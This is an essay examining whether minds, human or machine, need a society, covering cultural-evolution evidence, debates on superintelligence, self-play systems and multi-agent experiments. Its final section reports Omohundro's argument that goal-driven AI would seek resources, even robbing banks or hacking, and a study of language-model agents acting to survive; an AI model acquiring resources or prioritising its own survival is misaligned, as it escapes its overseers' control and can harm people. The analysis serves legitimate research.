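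The size of the effect depends on how the copies vary. Henrich used a distribution in which exceptionally good copies are fairly common. Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien objected to this, and *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* repeats the calculation with the ordinary bell curve. A smaller population still loses skills under the bell curve, but less easily than under Henrich's distribution.

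Critics also dispute the facts. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions Dwight Read's objection that some small populations maintain very complex technology. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology that found the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes. This fits poorly with Henrich's model, which predicts that the most difficult skills should be lost first.

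Comparisons between societies also give mixed results. Studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no link between population size and tools, but Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, looked at 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Part of the reason may be that population size is the wrong measure. In a computer simulation of African hunter-gatherers, *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* found that small groups could keep complex skills as long as they picked up skills from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them.

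Experiments don't settle the matter either. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and their colleagues showed people a video of an expert tying a set of climbing knots. These people then made videos for the next set of learners, and so on for ten generations. Some learners saw a video by one person from the previous generation, and others saw videos by five. Skill declined in both cases, but less among those who learned from five people.

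*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result. Participants made paper planes and tried to improve on the designs of one, two or four earlier people. Among these groups, only those who saw one person's designs made planes that flew further over the generations. People who saw more designs may have had too much to remember and found it harder to choose what to copy. However, people who worked entirely alone improved about as much as those with one model, so improving the planes didn't require learning from others. Henrich's argument is about skills that no one could work out alone, and tying the knots is closer to those.

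Kayak-making is a better example of such a skill. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-western Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors were as intelligent as their parents and badly needed these things, but they did without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island came and taught them again. Whatever the effect of population size, this is strong evidence for a modest version of the collective claim, that much of what people can do depends on knowledge they could not replace by thinking.

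### Whether every mind would need company

All this evidence comes from a species that evolved to learn from others. For as long as there have been humans, nearly every baby who survived had people around to talk to it, so there was no advantage in being able to develop without them. Sight offers a comparison. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first few months, and the cat stayed almost blind in that eye after they opened it. But a chick can see well enough to peck at grain within a day or so of hatching, so cats need early visual experience because of how their brains develop, rather than because all sight requires it.

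Some animals become intelligent, in a limited way, without company. An octopus never knows its parents and lives mostly alone, yet it can learn to unscrew a jar to reach a crab. This contradicts the broadest form of the developmental claim, that no mind can become intelligent on its own. It doesn't show whether a solitary animal could reach human intelligence. Humans are the only species to have done so. They are very social, but they also have hands, live on land and have long childhoods, and we can't tell from a single case which of these traits were necessary.

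The constitutive claim concerns what intelligence is rather than what produces it, so it cannot be tested in the same way. If a solitary animal turned out to be very clever, someone who thinks that reasoning partly consists of answering to others would say that the animal's cleverness was something other than reasoning.

To show that every mind needs a society, someone would have to identify something that only other minds can supply. The homesigners come closest to an example, since they failed to count exactly although they handled money every day. They lacked a system of symbols and practice in using it. Children get both from other people, but the studies don't show that people are the only possible source, and research on children can't establish whether a machine could get them another way.

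## Whether a machine would need a society too

People often carry the evidence about children over to machines. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People owe most of what they can do to their society rather than to their individual brains.
2. A machine would depend on a society in the same way.
3. It could get what it needed only by living in a society as a member.
4. No machine can do that.

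It follows that no machine will match people, let alone surpass them. Hardly anyone defends all four steps. François Chollet used the first two to argue that no machine could quickly outpace the civilisation around it. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has long defended the third.

### A better brain in the same world

In his 2017 essay, Chollet describes a talented person born 10,000 years ago. She would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Her brain was just as good as an average person's today, but she could do far less. He summarized his view as "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", a line Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in our world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.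 If brains were decisive, he added, people with exceptional IQs would be solving the great open problems, and mostly they aren't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with this part and cited William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his working life in clerical jobs.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky objects that the same reasoning would apply to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it doesn't follow that no human can reach the Moon. Humans and chimpanzees have the same planet to work with, and they did different things with it because their brains differ.

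Some chimpanzees have been raised in human civilisation, which weakens Chollet's possible answer that people also had a civilisation. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. For a while Gua obeyed more spoken instructions than the boy did, but she never learned to speak. Researchers taught two other apes, Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, to sign. Collins (2024) writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that neither got very far with language, mainly, he thinks, because they lacked the right brain and anatomy.

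A person's ability depends on her brain and her society together, as a rectangle's area depends on its width and height, so it can't be divided into a share from each. Chollet compared people with similar brains in very different societies, so society seemed to explain almost everything. The Kelloggs raised a chimpanzee alongside their son in the same house, so there the brain seemed to explain the difference. Yudkowsky adds that people's brains differ very little compared with what engineers might build. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from the careers of gifted people about a machine that was that much larger or faster.

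One of Yudkowsky's examples fits Chollet's view better than his own. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. People in 2017 knew this only because others had discovered it in the meantime.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems by any means, including technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, but human techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so they expect machines to take a long time to overtake us in it.

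This last step depends on how fast machines improve. Suppose the best-equipped people have 1,000 times as much techne as the worst-equipped. A machine that doubled its techne every year would need about ten years to cross that range, but one that increased it tenfold every year would need three. An AI system with access to the internet and a computer also starts with many of the tools well-equipped people use.

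The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang draws a similar distinction in his 2021 essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Someone who multiplies with Arabic numerals will beat someone who uses Roman ones, but that doesn't make her more intelligent. Newton's invention of calculus let him solve new problems, but it helped the rest of humanity far more than it helped him. Chiang therefore thinks that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisations and not to individuals. De Vries mostly accepts this point in *Until Its Time Comes*.

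When an AI system produces a useful proof or program, developers can train the next system on it, whereas Newton could not copy calculus into other people's heads or rebuild his own brain around it. Genewein and colleagues compare this training to cultural evolution, and it would give machines a version of the process that Chiang attributes to civilisation. Barak argues against Chollet that even if civilisation accounts for most scientific progress, simulating a large population of average people at high speed would still accelerate science.

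Yudkowsky also argues that one agent could outdo a civilisation's efforts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of people, guided by four chess masters, in a single game over the internet. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow. However, Kasparov had learned from trainers and books since childhood, so the game doesn't show that he could have managed without a society. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is better evidence that an agent can, at least for tasks with clear rules for winning.

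### Collins and unwritten knowledge

Collins regards human intelligence as a property of societies, and thinks that brains mostly extract knowledge from the groups around them. His view comes from studying experts. For 45 years he followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he learned their way of talking well enough to pass as one of them in tests.

His argument rests partly on what it means to use a language. He thinks it means following rules as the language's speakers do, including knowing when to break them. A soldier can repeat the same salute all day, but if you greet a colleague with the same cheerful "Good morning!" every time you pass her desk, she will think you are joking or unwell. No list of instructions covers every such case, and people learn to judge them by living among others.

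According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's review of Collins's 2018 book, he held that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, could never produce human-level language. He thought an AI would have to learn the nuances by living among people. Language models have since become fluent by training mainly on text. Collins now says they succeeded because they come closer to socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, but that they are still missing something important.

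Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of carbon dioxide laser that many scientists tried to build from circuit diagrams. They put the capacitor, a heavy component the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Groups with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. The short wire turned out to be essential, but someone could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked. The explanation was published only later.

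Collins and Thorne believe that new science generally begins in conversation within small groups of experts who trust one another. A language model gets the knowledge only after someone has written it down. In their view, models seem to become cleverer because people keep writing down more solutions.

Collins and Thorne tested this in April 2025 with a new version of a well-known puzzle. In the original, a game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. She should switch to box B, which now has a two-thirds chance of holding the car. Collins and Thorne added only that the game takes place after an apocalypse. All 20 chatbots they tried recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. In that case she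 should usually keep box A, which has a two-thirds chance of holding one.

The contrast is striking, but the test was small. The researchers left out four of the 14 people who replied, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The puzzle also leaves out which prize the contestant wants, and the chatbots are now old. A bigger problem is that neither failure nor success by a chatbot would count against Collins and Thorne's view. They expect later models to get the puzzle right, and say in advance that this will be because people have discussed it or developers have corrected the answer by hand.

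A fairer test would use many new, unpublished puzzles. Collins has tried one, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts chatbots' failures into 13 kinds and attributes them mainly to where the models get their information, but a list of failures can't establish their cause without such a comparison.

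Even if they are right about text, the laser doesn't show that a machine needs a society. Somebody built the first working laser without copying it from anyone, and Collins and Thorne think the inventor probably reasoned about the length of the wire. A machine that could run its own experiments might find the answer the same way. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about humanity, which had no aliens to learn from.

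### Whether chatbots now belong to a society

Collins wrote in 2024 that a machine would need to understand speech and recognise objects before anyone could bring it up like a child. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, many of which have made progress on both conditions because they can listen, speak and interpret pictures.

They do much worse on his other conditions. Children first learn from a few people who agree about the world. Collins suggests that if a parent called the same toy a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child would never learn to name things or grasp what truth is. Scientists likewise learn their trade in small groups that are careful about whom they admit. A chatbot that talks to everybody is in almost the opposite situation.

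The chatbot also learns little from these conversations, because its developer normally fixes the model's internal numbers before releasing it. The chatbot may keep notes about a user, and the developer may later train a new model on some of the conversations, but the conversations do not by themselves change the model. Talking to a million people is therefore not much like growing up among them, since a child remembers much of what people tell her.

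Collins and Thorne think models have come closer to living in a society but are not there yet. They can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did. Like Collins, it would still lack the general training in physics that comes first. They think machines could perhaps have a properly structured upbringing, and would welcome experiments to test this. So the most prominent defender of the third step does not accept the fourth.

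Collins also uses a different standard from the one that matters for surpassing people. His test is whether a machine could take a person's place in society without anyone noticing, and he accepts that machines have been better than people at some kinds of thinking since the slide rule. An AI that always seemed slightly odd to its colleagues would fail this test, but it could still do better research than they do.

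### Receiving a society's work as text

The most direct reply to the third step is that a machine can inherit what a society has produced without growing up in one. The first version of AlphaGo learned from records of human games, whereas a young player would have learned by losing to stronger players. Language models learn from human records on a far larger scale. The adult homesigners in Nicaragua lacked number words and practice in using them, but a language model gets the words and millions of worked examples from its training text.

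Collins argues against this with a thought experiment about a baby who is born able to read and has only the internet to learn from. She would meet every opinion, with no way of telling which to trust, and would never form a stable picture of the world. He thinks an AI has the same problem because it "is not born into a society, it is born into a body of text".

Collins and Thorne report results that suggest the problem is manageable. They asked 18 chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, a question on which the internet contains a lot of nonsense, and all 18 said no. Human raters had probably helped, and Collins calls this socialisation after the fact. But it also means a machine can get some of the benefits of an upbringing without being brought up in a society.

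What a machine inherits from people leaves out whatever nobody wrote down, and it makes the machine's starting point depend on them. It also doesn't show that the machine can add anything of its own. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) compares these models to writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others know, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise that information. The price of wheat, for example, reflects thousands of harvests and purchases that no single buyer knows about. The paper argues that it is a mistake to think of a language model as a mind that might overtake ours.

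But calling something a technology doesn't limit what it can do. Markets, for example, already coordinate more information than any person could. The comparison matters more if models can only rearrange what people have supplied, as the abstraction barrier would imply. Progress would then depend on people supplying more, unless training by trial and error overcomes the barrier.

### One supermind or many minds

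James Evans, who co-wrote that article, has since gone further, arguing with colleagues that AI agents are minds that will take part in society alongside us. Earlier leaps in intelligence, they say, came when individuals formed a larger thinking unit, first in primate groups, then through language, and later through writing, law and bureaucracy. They expect the next leap to follow the same pattern, with eight billion people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem might make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

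Even if machines need a society, they may still surpass human intelligence. Evans and colleagues think an intelligence explosion has already begun, and reject only the idea that it will produce one enormous mind. If they are right, the dependence of intelligence on society is a reason to expect superhuman capability.

The historical pattern is a weak reason to rule out a single mind. Our ancestors could not enlarge, speed up or copy their brains, so they got more done mainly by joining forces. Engineers building AI have more options. It is also unclear whether a thousand copies of one model are a society in the relevant sense. Yudkowsky thinks the distinction matters little in practice if a hundred agents pursue a goal as coherently as one would. It matters for Evans and colleagues' proposals for governing AI, which rely on some AI systems checking others as courts check governments, because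 copies with the same goals and errors might be poor checks on each other.

Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. A group might work like a company, dividing a problem among specialists, or like a market, in which agents trade and prices guide their work. It could also avoid some of the problems of human organisations. If every manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 workers needs four levels of supervision, and information gets lost at each. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every worker directly.

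Specialisation can also build on itself, because a group that becomes more efficient can use what it saves to support more specialists. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. But they say that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial. If a developer tells one copy of a model to act as a lawyer and another to act as an engineer, both still know the same things, and the gains come mostly from doing many tasks at once.

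A society might also give machines something new to learn from. Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and his colleagues argued in 2023 that AI was becoming limited less by how well it absorbs data than by the supply of new data. Interaction among agents can provide new data, because whenever one agent improves, the others face a new problem. This is a better reason to think a machine needs a society than any comparison with childhood. But the argument doesn't require the other agents to be human, so a machine that needed a society might find one among other machines.

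Such a society might still leave machines bad at dealing with people. Genewein and colleagues list the design of superintelligent systems that cooperate well with people as an open problem, and cite 2026 work by Trivedi and colleagues, whose phrase "solipsistic superintelligence" suggests an extremely capable system that has never had to take other minds into account. Lemurs from larger groups did better only on the social task, and machines may be similar. A system could learn to design proteins alone, but it would be surprising if it learned to settle a quarrel between neighbours alone.

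## Experiments on AI systems alone and in groups

Researchers can train an AI system in isolation to see how intelligent it becomes, an experiment that would be unethical with a child. They can also give the same problems to one copy of a system and to a group of copies, which is impossible with people.

### Learning Go from nothing

The best-known machine to learn alone is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and his colleagues described in 2017. Its neural network takes a position on the Go board and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. At first the network's numbers were random, and it played terribly. It improved by repeating three steps:

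1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it looks ahead along about 1,600 lines of play, spending most of them on moves that the network favours or that have worked out well so far. It then tends to choose the move it explored most.
2. At the end, it applies the rules of Go to find out which side won.
3. It adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and the estimates of who will win come closer to what happened.

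Suppose the network gives a certain move a probability of only 10%. The search finds that the move the network rated highest loses a group of stones, so it spends 1,200 of its 1,600 lines on the 10% move. Training then pushes that move's probability towards 1,200/1,600, or 75%. The next search starts from a better guess and can find subtler mistakes.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and his colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was beating it. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", long zigzag chases that end in capture, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

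Its successor AlphaZero used almost the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. In 1,000 later games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. The four-hour figure is a little misleading, because AlphaZero trained on thousands of specialised chips and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours.

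### Whether a copy counts as company

Someone who thinks that every mind needs company could reply that AlphaGo Zero had an opponent, a copy of itself. The copy was useful because it was always exactly as strong as the program. A beginner who only plays champions loses every game and can't tell which of her moves were good. Whenever the program improved, it also faced a harder opponent, which is the kind of new problem that Duéñez-Guzmán and his colleagues expect agents to provide for one another.

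But the copy contained no knowledge that the program lacked, and it couldn't explain a move or pass on a tradition. If such a copy counts as a society, then any program that can be copied can have one, and the developmental claim is no longer a reason to think machines will fall short.

Some machines have learned without even an opponent. In 2019 Forest Agostinelli and his colleagues described DeepCubeA, which learned to solve the Rubik's cube. It practised on cubes scrambled from the solved position and learned to estimate how many moves each one was from the solution. It solved every test cube and found the shortest possible solution about 60% of the time.

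In each case, people supplied the game or puzzle and its exact rules, so the program did not have to work out what was worth doing or whether it had succeeded.

### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies self-play to a broader skill, reasoning about computer programs. A language model invents tasks and then tries to solve them. Suppose it writes a program that doubles a number and adds 1. It can turn this into three kinds of task:

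- given the program and the input 3, work out the output (7)
- given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it (3)
- given that 3 produces 7 and 5 produces 11, write the program

An ordinary computer runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output for the same input. The computer also checks the model's solutions. The model earns one reward for correct solutions and another for proposing tasks that it solves only some of the time. Proposing a task that it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 7/8, and proposing one that it always or never solves earns nothing, so the model does best by proposing tasks at the edge of its ability.

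This helped a model with seven billion adjustable numbers do better on tests that people had written. Its average score rose from about 57% to 62% in programming and from about 24% to 39% in mathematics, although it had practised only on programs. The gain in mathematics is some evidence that a model can learn something general from problems it sets itself.

R-Zero, a later system that Chengsong Huang and his colleagues described in August 2025, shows why the checker matters. One copy of a model sets mathematics problems and another solves them. The solver attempts each problem several times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct, without a computer program to verify it. The models still improved at first. But as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the solver was increasingly learning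 from its own wrong answers.

The "zero" in these names refers only to the practice problems. Both methods start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and *Absolute Zero* also relies on a programming language that people designed. AlphaGo Zero comes much closer to starting from nothing, but it learned only Go. These experiments show that a machine that has learned from human knowledge can then improve without people supplying every lesson. They don't show that a machine could acquire general intelligence alone, because no one has yet trained a broadly capable system without human text.

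### Conversation inside one model

A single model might contain a kind of society. Developers train "reasoning models" to write out their working before they answer, and reward them for correct answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this working is often like a conversation between people with different views, and that the conversation helps.

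The researchers gave 8,262 problems to reasoning models and to similar models without reasoning training. A second AI system then read the models' working and counted four behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another point of view, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. To check whether this second system could tell speakers apart, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates between two people and 69% in debates among four.

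In written reasoning of the same length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 to include a question and answer, and about 21 points more likely to include a shift of view. These behaviours were more common on harder problems, but that alone doesn't show that they help, since harder problems could prompt them even if they didn't.

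So the researchers used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into 32,768 patterns, and picked one that tends to occur with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while a small reasoning model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

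| Surprise pattern | Countdown problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening other patterns at random helped much less, so the large gain did not come just from disturbing the network. But weakening the pattern lowered performance by only about three points, which suggests the model had not relied on it much. Strengthening it also made the model check its results almost six more times per problem. Persistently trying and checking combinations helps in Countdown, so the extra persistence might explain much of the gain.

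In another experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained small models to imitate either conversations or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. They then trained both groups of models on Countdown by trial and error.

| Model | Stage of training | After conversations | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | step 150 | 40% | 18% |

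The conversations gave these models a better start, but a Qwen model that had imitated neither eventually caught up with the one trained on conversations. It began to question itself and consider competing ideas along the way, although the researchers rewarded it only for right answers and a correct layout.

### A social process or a borrowed style

Evans and colleagues take these results as evidence that "robust reasoning is a social process", which models rediscover when trained to give correct answers. Two of these three authors wrote the study with Kim and Lai, so their endorsement is not independent.

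A more modest explanation is that a language model learns to imitate conversation before anyone trains it to reason, because human writing is full of interviews, arguments and forum threads. When people think something through in writing, they often say "wait" or "but what if". A model that imitates this will tend to check its work too, and training by trial and error will strengthen the habit because checking leads to right answers. On this account, the checking helps, and conversation is only the form in which the model learned to do it. Evans and colleagues describe every number in such a model as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange", which fits this explanation at least as well as their own.

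Words such as "wait" and "but" may make a model appear to hesitate after its answer has stopped changing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point at which a model had settled on its answer and compared the sentences before and after it. These words were among the most common markers of reconsideration on both sides. *SteadyThought* (2026) tries to stop models from switching too often between lines of thought. When it prepares training examples, it makes words such as "other" and "alternative" much less likely, so that the model continues with its current idea.

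AlphaGo Zero gives another reason for doubt, because it compares possible moves and abandons bad ones without language, using a search its designers built in. Considering alternatives is therefore useful even when it doesn't resemble a conversation. Kim, Lai and colleagues don't claim to know whether a reasoning model simulates a group or a single mind talking to itself.

A fairer comparison would use monologues that contain as many false starts and checks as the conversations. If the conversations still worked better, the different voices would probably matter. An even more revealing experiment would train a model on text with all dialogue removed, then test whether rewarding right answers led it to produce dialogue.

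### One agent or several

Five agents may do better than one only because they use five times as much computing power, so a fair test gives the single agent the same total budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) attempted such a test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

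The table shows the average success rates. The last two columns give the change relative to a single agent for the best and worst kind of group on each task.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Change, best group | Change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
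| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of group, the change was −0.3%, but it varied greatly among them. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read a company's filings while another looks at the news and a third studies its operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. Making an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

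The researchers conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Office work is an exception in their results, so this is a rough guide at best. They limited every system to the same total number of steps, but they report that the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computing, while the losses on other tasks occurred despite it. For software and command-line tasks, they tested each system on only 20 problems, so small differences there mean little.

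Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the number of tokens each system could use for thinking. Their questions require several facts in a row, such as who wrote a book, where she was born and which river runs through that town. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent got 41.8% right on average, and five kinds of agent group got between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent got 42.6% and the best group 42.3%. Debate was usually the best way to organise a group, and with the strongest model it sometimes beat a single agent.

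They explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything the single agent can see, *M* is the set of messages that agents write based on *C*, and *I* is how much one thing reveals about another. The theorem is that the messages can't reveal more about the answer than *C* does. Similarly, a committee that reads summaries of a case file can't learn more about the case than someone who has read and remembers the whole file.

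Real models do overlook things. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words in the material with random ones, the single agent still did better, but when they replaced 70%, the group did better. Dividing the work seems to help when it is hard to tell what is relevant. The theorem also doesn't apply when agents bring in facts from different places, as in financial analysis, where each agent can look up documents that the others haven't seen. Human committees are often useful because their members also know different things before they meet.

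Larger groups also need more computation to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, but the result suggests that a thousand agents would need a better way to organise themselves than eight do.

### Why copies add less than different people

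Suppose eleven people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, because six or more of them will seldom be wrong on the same question. If eleven copies of a model with 70% accuracy always give the same answer, their majority is right only 70% of the time.

Copies of a model don't always agree, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Voting can remove errors that come from this randomness, but it lowers accuracy on questions the model is more likely to get wrong than right. If each copy has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding more copies brings this closer to zero.

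People also share mistakes, but their different teachers, jobs and experiences make them less likely to share every mistake. Kim, Gu and colleagues report an overlap of 0.41 to 0.50 between their agents' work, where 1 would be complete duplication, though they define this measure in two different ways.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using them together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Developers train their models on much the same text, which may explain the similarity. A group of different AGI systems might therefore still have some of the blind spots that identical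 copies share.

### A social network for machines

The groups in these experiments were small, and researchers told them how to cooperate. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger and less organised. Its agents write posts, comment and vote, as people do on Reddit. Evans and colleagues call it an early glimpse of the society they expect. More than two million agents have registered, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 active ones in the first eight months. It also mentions continuing arguments about whether some accounts really belong to people.

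Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested what Moltbook's agents could do together. They used agents disguised as ordinary members to post 2,158 very difficult questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Two of the models that Moltbook's agents use most often answered 7.0% and 15.7% of these questions correctly when working alone. Agents discussing the questions on Moltbook reached the right answer 0.14% of the time.

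Most of this gap arises because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, one model working alone got five right and the other got seven. At least one comment was right for four of these questions, and the discussion as a whole was right for three. These numbers are too small to rank groups against individuals, but there is no sign that the discussions helped. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

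An easier test spread the facts needed for a simple calculation across several comments. One post asked how many points a basketball player had scored in four years, while comments said that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points in each. Agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems like this. But 11 of the 12 answers they did give were correct, so they could combine what others had written when they tried.

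People might ignore most of these posts too, but Li and colleagues did not test any people. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that the agents also work elsewhere as assistants and programmers, and that taking part in Moltbook is optional. Li and colleagues' test is good evidence that many capable agents do not automatically become a capable society, but it is much weaker evidence about what the same agents could do with a shared goal and a reason to reply.

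### Whether agents build on one another's work

AI agents can spread news without building up knowledge as human cultures do. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and his colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the agents knew about the party, but none had learned to do anything new.

Moltbook gives agents little chance to improve an idea through discussion. Li and colleagues found that even the most popular posts usually attracted separate replies rather than exchanges between agents. An agent could still take up an idea in a later post, so a proper test would follow particular techniques for months and check whether agents who arrived later could do things the first ones could not.

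Machines have built on earlier work when people organised the process. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and his colleagues at DeepMind described in 2023, keeps a store of short programs written to solve a mathematical problem. It prompts a language model to improve on some of the best ones, then automatically scores each new program and adds the good ones to the store. One problem was to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set mathematicians had found contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

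The language model did not change during this process. The improvement accumulated in the store of programs, much as knowledge accumulates in a society's books and tools. Unlike the islanders in Henrich's model of Tasmania, a computer makes perfect copies, so even a single model with a store can keep everything it has found. But it needs a reliable way to tell which programs are better, and people had to provide that for FunSearch.

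## What happens when several AI systems compete for resources

FunSearch and the agent teams worked for the people who ran the experiments. AI systems with different owners or goals might instead compete for chips, electricity and money. If they put most of their effort into fighting one another, perhaps none would get far ahead of people.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), gives the standard reason to expect AI systems to compete for resources. Whatever a system's goal is, it can usually achieve more with more computing power, energy and money, so it has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless something counteracts it.

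In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. Money could buy it chess books and tutors, and computing power could help it search for better moves, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. It also has a reason to hurry, because it can use early gains for longer and keep them from its rivals.

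The argument applies best to goals without a natural end, since a system that only has to book a flight has little use for extra computing power. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language models in a simulated world with sources of energy and gave them no instruction to survive. All of them behaved as if they were trying to survive, but some looked after only themselves while others gave up resources for the group. The study suggests that they learned this behaviour from human writing, which is a different cause from the one Omohundro proposed.

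AI systems can also compete on their owners' behalf without wanting anything for themselves. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that programs gathering training text for language models sent so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down.

### What rivalry costs

If two equally capable systems compete for the same chips, each has to spend some effort outbidding the other or guarding what it has. Neither gets ahead, and both have less effort left for improving themselves. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets up a small version of this problem, in which five agents share a server. Each agent does better work with more computing power, but if they request too much in total, the server cuts everyone's allocation.

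Economists have a standard model of such contests, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Several equal rivals each decide how much to spend on winning a prize worth *V*, and a rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one rival spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, its expected profit is

$$\frac{x}{x+Y}\,V - x$$

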